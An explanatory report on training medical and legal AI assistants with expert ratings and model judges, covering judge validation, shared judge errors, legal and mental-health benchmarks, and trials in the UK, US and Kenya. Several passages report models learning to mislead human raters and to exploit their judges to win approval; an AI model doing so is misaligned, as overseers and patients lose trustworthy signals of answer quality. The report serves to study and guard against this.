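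Even if a reward model records the spread of expert opinion accurately, reinforcement learning can train an assistant to give the majority's answer almost every time. Suppose 60% of doctors prefer answer A to answer B. A well-fitted reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If the drift penalty β is 0.1, the best strategy in reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55. An assistant that used to give the two answers equally often would then give A about 98% of the time, although 40% of doctors prefer B.

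Chandak and colleagues had each model answer every dilemma ten times. A typical model made the same choice at least nine times on more than 80% of the dilemmas, and the models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most. Millions of people who ask the same model will therefore mostly get the same opinion, even where several doctors might give different ones.

Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating and recording that outlook with each score. The developer of a crisis service could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. The developer would need enough ratings from each group to train on, and would have to say openly whose standard it had chosen. The method is harder to apply to a general chatbot because it may be unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious. Jafari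 and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour, though caution can be harmful if it drives away someone who has nobody else to talk to.

For some decisions, the assistant can present the disagreement to the user. If doctors are divided over whether a seriously ill woman should continue aggressive treatment or move to palliative care, their rubric could reward an answer that explains both choices and asks what matters most to her. A man with chest pain, however, needs a single instruction, so the doctors writing the rubric should settle any disagreement about its wording before training begins.

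## Using model judges to extend expert labels

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. Suppose a developer trains on 5,000 legal questions and the model writes eight answers to each. Lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document, so scoring all 40,000 answers would take about 3,150 hours. Lawyers can't score the answers in advance either, because the model writes them during training.

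A reward model or a model judge can stand in for the lawyer. A model judge doesn't need to be trained on experts' labels, but the developer still needs those labels to check whether its judgments are good.

Model judges can cost far less than experts. *Hippocrates* (2024), which presents a set of open medical models, used GPT-4 to judge a doctor's and two chatbots' answers to patients' questions. This produced 15,258 training samples for $120, or less than a cent each. The same number of expert judgements would cost about $61,000 at $125 an hour and JudgmentBench's median pace for comparisons.

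Many researchers have used model judges with little checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate the judge, and another 21 used one to four.

### Checking a judge against experts

To validate a judge, the developer first sets aside some expert-labelled answers and keeps them out of the judge's instructions and training. The experts and the judge should use the same rubric. The set also needs plenty of dangerous answers. If only 5% of 200 answers are dangerous, the test includes only ten dangerous answers, and catching eight would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%.

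*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) is a good example of the procedure. Six medical experts each assessed 200 answers, including 15 control items used to measure how well the experts agreed. The researchers excluded one expert as an outlier and measured agreement between the remaining experts and the judge at a kappa of 0.649. A senior physician then reviewed 74 disagreements and found six recurring patterns. A developer can use such a review to decide which instructions to rewrite, but then needs new items to test the revised version.

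The next step is to compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66 to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The rate can depend heavily on whether the judge has to match any one expert or the majority. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

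Bentley and colleagues tested model judges on VERA-MH, the suicide-safety evaluation whose rating form their clinicians used. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's alpha against their majority ratings was 0.81. A majority vote removes some individual slips and is therefore easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o was better than a clinician. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

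The developer should then separate errors by severity. Clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 322 of 1,350 comparisons, and GPT-4o gave a milder rating in 61 of those 322. Those 61 errors are only 4.5% of all comparisons, but about 19% of the ones clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

The judge that agrees most with clinicians overall can also miss the most cases of serious harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha against the clinicians' majority, at 0.82, but caught the smallest share of the 106 ratings that the majority considered highly harmful, at 77%. GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha of 0.78 but caught 85%. The difference is only eight ratings and could be chance, but a developer worried about users' suicide risk would want to know about it before choosing a judge.

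A single average can also hide a criterion that the judge handles badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

Finally, the developer has to repeat the check during training, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model's answers and a check on the starting model soon goes out of date. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' majority was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. GPT-4o may be better at assessing its own style, although the other judges showed a similar pattern. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports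 that a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, but warns that all the answers came from one model.

### Errors that judges share

A model judge can agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other and still be a worse guide for training, because combining several judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose three doctors each miss 20% of dangerous answers and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of the doctors misses only about 10%. If three model judges each miss 20% and all overlook the same answers, their majority vote still misses 20%. Training on that vote rewards the missed answers and makes similar ones more common.

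*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a shared error of this kind. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 answers without seeing the verdicts of four model judges. The stricter clinician rated 52% of the answers appropriate, and all four judges gave that rating to more of them, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The gap was smaller against the more lenient clinician, so the result depends partly on whose standard is right. However, three of the four judges were also more lenient than the clinicians' consensus.

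Running a judge repeatedly won't reveal this problem. Each judge in the VERA-MH study rated very consistently over five runs, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, including on the cases it got wrong. Adding different judges may help, but Williams and colleagues found that combining judges' verdicts improved agreement with clinicians only slightly.

### LegalRewardBench

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on legal answers. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions on Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. The judge has to pick the better answer in each pair.

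About 30 models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. Software scored the tasks with a checkable result. For predicted prison sentences, for example, it deducted one point from 100 for each month of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest against the rubrics. The researchers then selected pairs of answers in which the better one led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half.

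Five master's students in law spent a total of 560 hours checking the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic preference. In a separate blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time and with the automatic preference 79.9% of the time, counting ties.

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the reference answer | 91.8% |
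| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the reference answer | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain and choose | 79.0% |
| Best existing fine-tuned reward model | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to return a single score | 73.0% |

Huang and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 pairs labelled by GPT-5.2, but showing the untrained model a reference answer helped more. For a developer with little expert time, one lawyer's correct answer to each question may therefore help more than thousands of machine-labelled pairs. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy slightly, to 86.0%, and Kimi K2.5's from 80.7% to 71.8%.

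Judges that ranked higher on LegalRewardBench also tended to choose better answers when they had to pick one of four that a small model had written for each question. The judges' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.98, and the best judge raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3. But this test used only 50 questions from each of two other benchmarks, and one of them, LawBench, had also supplied some of LegalRewardBench's questions.

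Keeping only pairs where the student and the automatic scorer agree removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes every pair where the student correctly disagreed with the scorer. The scorer's accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore 100%, however often it was wrong on the full set. Another judge that makes the same mistakes as Gemini will also score higher than it should. The 10% minimum gap also removes close calls, so the accuracy figures apply to relatively clear cases.

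For the writing tasks, the students could also read the automatic scorer's reasons before deciding. Agreement was highest on these tasks, at 96% between people and 90% with the automatic preference, but students who read the reasons were no longer judging the answers independently of the scorer. The preferred answers were also longer overall, averaging 643 characters against 482, so a judge that favours length would score somewhat higher than it should.

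A developer using this method should save the rejected pairs instead of deleting them. A senior lawyer could label a sample of them, which would show how accurate the model judge is when a student and a machine disagree.

Another test has the same name, but no human checked its labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a passage that supports the answer. They mixed the passage with irrelevant ones, or removed it so that the right response was to say the evidence was insufficient. Four models wrote answers, and a model judge labelled them, producing 1,220 pairs.

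Using labels from three other judges reversed only 1.2% of the preferences, which suggests the labels are consistent, but the judges could share the same mistakes. The pairs with the passage removed are more trustworthy, because the judge only has to recognise whether the model tried to answer. Franzone and colleagues could therefore decide the correct behaviour in advance without asking a lawyer about each pair.

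### LexRubric

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on single criteria instead of pairs. The benchmark has 649 questions on Chinese law and 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. Three experts scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions, and the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

The raw agreement is close to the 77.5% between physicians on HealthBench, but kappa is much higher than the physicians' 0.36. The figures imply that the judge and the experts would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, compared with 65% for the physicians. Chen and colleagues don't report in their main text how often the legal experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether a better judge could have matched the experts much more often.

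The experts may also have rushed their labels. Scoring cost about $1.50 per expert for each question. For that, an expert scored six answers, which took about 114 checks against criteria for an average question in the benchmark. Even at $5 an hour, $1.50 would pay for only 18 minutes. Writing a reference answer and rubric, by contrast, cost $44 to $74 per expert.

When ranking 18 models, three alternative judges agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on the order of about 99% of pairs. The experts agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on 90%. This gap is only weak evidence that the judges share errors, because the experts ranked just six models. Six models form 15 pairs, so 90% agreement means that an average of one and a half pairs were in a different order. The 18 models also included four very weak ones that any judge would put near the bottom.

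### Three tests in mental health

For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to assess answers to 100 questions from a public forum. Each question had answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an online therapist. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source, and marked the sentences that concerned them. Several model judges then did the same task.

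Most judges gave higher scores than the professionals, especially for factual consistency, where they often gave perfect or nearly perfect marks. All the judges gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even to answers that professionals had marked as potentially harmful. Li and colleagues found that most judges missed every toxic or incorrect sentence that at least two professionals had flagged. The judges caught some of the unauthorised medical advice, but not reliably.

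Most judges also ranked Gemini above GPT-4, whereas the professionals put GPT-4 first. This disagreement matters little, because the professionals scored the two models almost equally, at 3.28 and 3.26 on average. GPT-5 came closest to the professionals' ranking, so newer judges may have less trouble with relative quality. The sentences the judges missed are a more serious problem, because a developer would use a judge to find them.

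*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges with three experts trained in psychiatry. The dataset, MentalAlign-70k, covers ten answers to each of 1,000 messages, with each answer rated from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The judges ranked models much as the experts did on guidance and informativeness, with intraclass correlations of 0.85 to 0.95. They also ranked models fairly consistently with the experts on empathy, but with wide margins of error, and their empathy scores were 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts'. On safety, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.69.

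These correlations compare average scores for nine models, not scores for individual answers. The experts' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, so the judges had little difference to detect, and a low correlation was likely even if they recognised most dangerous answers. Averages can also hide rare dangerous answers. A model that scores 5 for safety on 99% of its answers and 1 on the rest still averages 4.96.

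The experts took 5 to 10 minutes to review ten answers, or about 4 to 9 seconds for each of the 70 ratings, including reading time. Badawi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that model judges inflate empathy scores, but weaker evidence about whether they can recognise an unsafe answer.

VERA-MH produced the most encouraging result of the three, probably mainly because its questions are narrow. A judge scoring "empathy" or "toxicity" has to decide what counts as either. Of the clinicians' 322 "high potential for harm" ratings, 144 were for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. A model can check for a missing question without much clinical judgement, but recognising that a friendly sentence diagnoses someone without enough information is harder.

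The tests also contained different amounts of harm. In VERA-MH, clinicians gave the most serious rating almost a quarter of the time, so a judge had plenty of harm to detect. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians more when the simulated user was in imminent danger and spoke openly about it, but real users often hint at suicidal thoughts instead. The clinicians shared an employer and training, which may have made their ratings easier to match. VERA-MH shows that a judge can apply a detailed checklist to fairly clear cases, but CounselBench shows that the same kind of model can miss harm when it has to find the problem itself.

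### Flowcharts and ready-made pairs

Developers can also save expert time by recording a doctor's method once and applying it many times, as Lyu and colleagues did with ClinAlign's principles. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried an earlier version of this idea in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*. They drew a flowchart of how a doctor conducts an outpatient consultation and turned its steps into rules. GPT-4 scored each of two possible replies from 0 to 2 on every rule, and the reply with the higher total became the preferred one.

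A reply that skipped a step earned only a tenth of the usual points for later steps. For example, a reply that named a disease before asking about symptoms could earn 0.2 points for the diagnosis instead of 2.

The researchers trained a model with DPO on these preferences and tested it on 72 simulated patients. It collected 24.1% of the important symptoms and got 56.7% of the diagnoses right, compared with 6.6% and 44.2% for a model trained on GPT-4's unaided choices. But the flowchart model did worse than the other model on two sets of more varied consultations, where a fixed order was less suitable.

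Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4 plan a separate consultation for each patient. The resulting model collected 32.1% of the symptoms and diagnosed 67.5% of patients correctly. It also did better on the varied consultations. These models are all old now, so the comparison is more useful than the scores.

A flowchart works only if doctors can specify the right order of steps in advance. It fails when a patient's condition calls for a different order, such as when a man with chest pain needs an ambulance before he answers any more questions. Letting a model write the plan removes that rigidity, but it depends on the model having learned what a good consultation looks like, and no doctor checks the plan.

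*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), a paper on protecting patients' privacy during training, created preference pairs without anyone labelling them. For each question in a collection of real consultations, the doctor's reply became the preferred answer. A small Llama model, instructed to respond as a non-expert and avoid detailed diagnosis, wrote the rejected one. Software then removed very short, repetitive or nearly identical replies, leaving roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs.

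The method assumes that the doctor's reply is better, which is reasonable when the other reply comes from a small model instructed to be vague. CounselBench shows that this assumption can fail badly against stronger models. The therapists' answers had the most votes on the forum, but professionals rated them an average of 2.60 out of 5, lower than the answers from any of the three models. If a developer had paired them with Llama 3.3's answers, which averaged 4.29, many of the labels would have favored the worse answer.

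Bhujel reduces this risk by making the machine's reply deliberately weak, but then the reward model learns mainly to distinguish a doctor's answer from a vague, amateurish one. It may learn to favor specific medical terms, which is little help in choosing between two detailed answers about a swollen calf when only one mentions a clot. Leading models now often write better answers than doctors, so a developer should ask other doctors to compare a sample of doctor and machine replies without knowing which is the machine's. If they often prefer the machine's reply, the developer can't assume the doctor's is better without checking.

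### Which items must return to a person

A developer can let a judge decide a criterion alone if it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, catches nearly all the serious errors, and has passed both tests on recent answers from the model in training. Where experts themselves disagree about the standard, no judge can settle it for them. A person should decide every criterion that fails these tests. Even for criteria that pass, some items still need an expert:

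- any answer that a judge flags as potentially harmful, even if the other judges approve it
- any pair where judges disagree, or where one changes its choice when the answers swap places
- questions unlike those in the validation set, such as questions about a new drug warning or another country's housing law
- some of the highest-scoring answers from each stage of training, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge
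- a random sample of the answers that every judge approved

The random sample matters because when all the judges make the same error, they don't disagree, so the answer isn't flagged. If 1% of the approved answers are dangerous, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of containing at least one dangerous answer. A lawyer working at the median speed in JudgmentBench could score 300 answers in about 24 hours, compared with 3,150 hours for all 40,000. If the lawyer finds a dangerous answer, the developer should pause training, search for similar answers, and correct and revalidate the judge before using its scores again.

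## When expert approval is a poor guide to safe advice

A developer that checks its model judges carefully and keeps experts involved where they are needed can end up with a model that doctors rate very highly. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, it reported that physicians had rated 99.6% of the responses they reviewed as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*.

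A rating like that is good evidence that experts found little wrong with the text. But suppose every doctor approves of telling the man with the swollen calf to have it examined today. The advice can still fail him in four ways:

- It may rest on a false belief that the doctors share.
- It may suit most people with his symptoms but not him, perhaps because a hospital scanned the leg yesterday.
- He may misunderstand it, or understand it and decide not to go.
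- He may go and be no better off, because he only had a strained muscle or because the clinic had no scanner.

### Judging a message without the person

A doctor rating a chatbot's answer has only the text, and can't ask about earlier scans or notice that the patient is short of breath, as a doctor in a clinic could. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same answer may help one user and harm another, depending on things the rater can't observe. If an answer suits 90% of the people who might send a particular message and harms the other 10%, every doctor could reasonably approve it. Adding more doctors would only make the approval look more certain, because they would all lack the same information.

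The user's message may be unreliable. In *When AI Colludes* (2026), the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen borrows the clinical term "collusion" for accepting a patient's account without testing it. A patient who fears detention may play down psychotic symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Clinicians compare such accounts with records, relatives' reports and their own observations. A rater can't make these comparisons, and a rater who takes the message at face value rewards the model for doing the same.

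Tahseen's article is an argument that cites data from users, and she did not test clinicians' labels. The data come from an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. People who leave feedback are not typical users, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone came to harm.

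Lawyers have the same problem when they judge advice knowing only the client's first message. The tenant without heating may not mention being two months behind on rent, which could affect whether it is safe to withhold more. A housing lawyer would ask to see the lease and the landlord's letters before advising.

A developer can test whether a model asks for missing facts by writing a complete case file and showing the model only what a typical person would say first. The model can learn the rest by asking. Experts then judge its final advice against the whole file, so a confident answer would fail if it missed an important fact, such as unpaid rent.

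### Shared habits and local rules

Experts can also agree on something false. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Agreement between psychiatrists about which users are in danger is therefore weak evidence that their judgment is correct.

Experts sometimes keep a habit even when the evidence against it is well known. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) lists overprescription of antibiotics among the frequent errors in Kenyan healthcare. A doctor who usually prescribes antibiotics for a viral sore throat is likely to approve an answer that recommends them. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% after the network added reminders to its records software and made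 other improvements. A model trained on ordinary practice before those changes would have learned to depart from the guidelines more often than not.

A guideline helps only if it suits the place where it is used. Clinicians at Penda asked for their AI assistant to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and to suggest locally available drugs. A specialist in Boston might give a top rating to an answer recommending a test that a small clinic in Nairobi can't perform. Experts' judgments also differ by specialty. For the same bad knee, a surgeon and a physiotherapist may each prefer the treatment they know best.

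Legal approval, too, is valid only in particular jurisdictions. The US lawyers in JudgmentBench, for example, couldn't vouch for a document for use in England. A developer should store the rater's jurisdiction and specialty with every judgement, and treat the approval as valid only within these.

### Whose priorities the answer reflects

Even when the facts are settled, the best advice may depend on what the person cares about. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, showed this with a request for growth hormone. According to JournalFeed's summary, *Medical AI*, a language model argued for the treatment when told to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist and against it when told to answer as the insurance company.

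Anyone who reads those prompts can see whose side the model was told to take. Training on ratings can also make a model take a side, but users can't see that this has happened. If a developer hires only endocrinologists to rate answers, the model may learn to favour treatment by default, and a family that would rather avoid years of injections won't know why the model is recommending them.

A lawyer and a tenant can agree on the odds of winning a case but disagree about whether to settle, only because they value certainty and speed differently. Suppose the landlord offers $4,000 now, and the lawyer thinks the tenant has a 60% chance of winning $10,000 in a year. Going to court would bring the tenant an average of $6,000 before costs, so the lawyer may rate "reject the offer" as the better advice. But a tenant who needs a deposit for a heated flat this week may sensibly take the $4,000.

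Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who co-wrote the review, has since helped to propose labels that would disclose the priorities built into clinical AI. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* gives the examples of saving costs, respecting patients' autonomy and favouring aggressive treatment. A label could help a hospital choose between products, but an individual patient would probably benefit more from an assistant that asks what matters to them and changes its advice accordingly. Developers can have patients and clients rate how well an answer reflects their priorities, which they know better than any expert does.

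### Errors that become more convincing

Training on approval rewards correct answers, but it also rewards wrong answers whose mistakes the rater misses. If raters approve every correct answer, then:

approval rate = c + (1 − c) × m

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, and m is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. If 70% of answers are correct and raters approve 30% of the wrong ones, they approve 79% of all answers.

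Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and expert raters approve every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 79%. If approval rises to 88% after training, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the model has become more accurate. It may now answer 83% of questions correctly, with raters still missing 30% of the errors. Or its accuracy may be unchanged, with raters now missing 60% of the errors, which doubles the share of answers that are wrong but approved from 9% to 18%.

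*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early experiment on this problem, using reading questions and programming tasks. Models rewarded for human approval learned to exploit weaknesses in people's judgement and persuade them of wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Those models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, many of their explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure".

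Neither task was medical or legal, and the models are now old, but the formula doesn't depend on how capable the model is. A developer also can't solve the problem just by rewarding correct answers, because a patient may ignore good advice that comes with a poor explanation.

The evidence from experts is less direct. In the infertility study described earlier, doctors most often chose the treatment plans of the model that hallucinated more. The result shows that doctors can prefer flawed plans, but it doesn't show that training on their approval causes flaws, because that model had learned only from demonstrations.

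A confident tone can also mislead readers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to state its confidence along with its advice. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency, so readers would have had no warning of those errors.

A developer can measure m directly to find out whether training has made errors more convincing. It collects wrong answers from before and after training, mixes them with correct ones, and asks experts who haven't seen any of the answers to find the mistakes. If the experts miss more errors in the answers from after training, part of the rise in approval doesn't reflect better answers. The experts need enough time to look things up, because otherwise the test mostly measures how fast they read.

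### Laypeople who consulted chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good medical answers lead to good decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

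Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group and use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses from each group.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
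|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used chatbots. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action, which they did about 43% of the time across all groups.

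The table shows success rates falling at two steps. For GPT-4o, the rate fell by 29 percentage points when a participant had to describe the problem, and by at least another 31 when the participant had to use the answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. In the most worrying example, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

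Participants also had difficulty choosing between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than in the full set of suggestions. A doctor reading such a conversation might approve it because the right condition appears in the list, without noticing that the user can't tell which one it is.

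Tests without human users did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and the scenarios where it did poorly were mostly different from those where people did poorly.

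The study is limited because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and someone in real pain might ask more questions. The models on their own also judged urgency correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, so participants who followed them perfectly would still have made many mistakes.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra, among others. In the OpenAI comparison described earlier, GPT-5.5 Instant was better at asking for missing context, which should help when users leave out details. No one has yet shown that ordinary people make better decisions with it, and neither physicians' ratings nor exam scores can show that.

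### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies they gave it. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as blood test results, and three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each case, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses in total.

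In 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two conditions. It underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, it made no such errors in 128 responses. The 51.6% therefore mainly reflects one difficult asthma case and can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT Health underestimates emergencies in general.

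OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, but the researchers had asked for one recommendation based on a single message.

A later experiment partly supports this objection. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic versions of the same cases. With the original prompt, which required an answer of one of four letters, the models underestimated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the models underestimated 50%. When the researchers kept the patient's wording but required a letter, the figure was 21%.

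Many of the free-text answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a ketone test result was high or if they couldn't do the test. Two AI judges had to sort each answer into a lettered category, and they usually put this advice under "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers safe, and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

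These results make the headline figure much less reliable, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself, and only one clinician reviewed the answers. Advice that depends on a test result also works only if the patient does the test and acts on the result. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues could ask as many questions as they liked, but many still left out important symptoms. Researchers could settle the argument by having real people talk to the product and recording where they decide to go for care.

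The objection also doesn't explain another failure that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. A 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions of his message without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood test results, which are no reason to withhold it. The answer format was the same in every version.

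OpenAI has since updated its models, with GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Those rates are much lower than 51.6%, but the cases were different, so we can't tell from them how much the models have improved.

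### A clinical assistant in Kenya

The results are more encouraging when a trained clinician uses the model. Penda Health's assistant, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician types notes. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. Penda used GPT-4o with detailed instructions and local guidelines, and did not train the model further.

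In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. About 49% of their visits had a treatment error, compared with about 57% in the other group.

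The tool worked much better once Penda had persuaded clinicians to act on it. In the first month, when clinicians had only basic training, treatment errors were 4.3% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to coach others, and told clinicians how often they left a red warning unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.

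Still, patients did not clearly do better. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

The physicians' ratings may also overstate the improvement, because the physicians judged written notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Treatment errors fell by 22% when GPT-4.1 did the rating, compared with 13% when physicians did, perhaps because a language model gives better ratings to notes that another model has helped to improve.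 OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

A separate trial then made patients' health its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, which is not a significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* nevertheless describes the tool as safe and says it improved clinical decisions.

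Both findings can be true, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake. This also makes a benefit hard to detect. If better decisions cut failures by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a trial would need roughly 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This trial had fewer than 5,000 in each. Based on a rough calculation from the published rates, the true effect could be anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more.

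An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her spot a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Stories like hers are a good reason to run a larger trial, but they can't replace one, because reporters rarely hear about patients for whom the tool made no difference.

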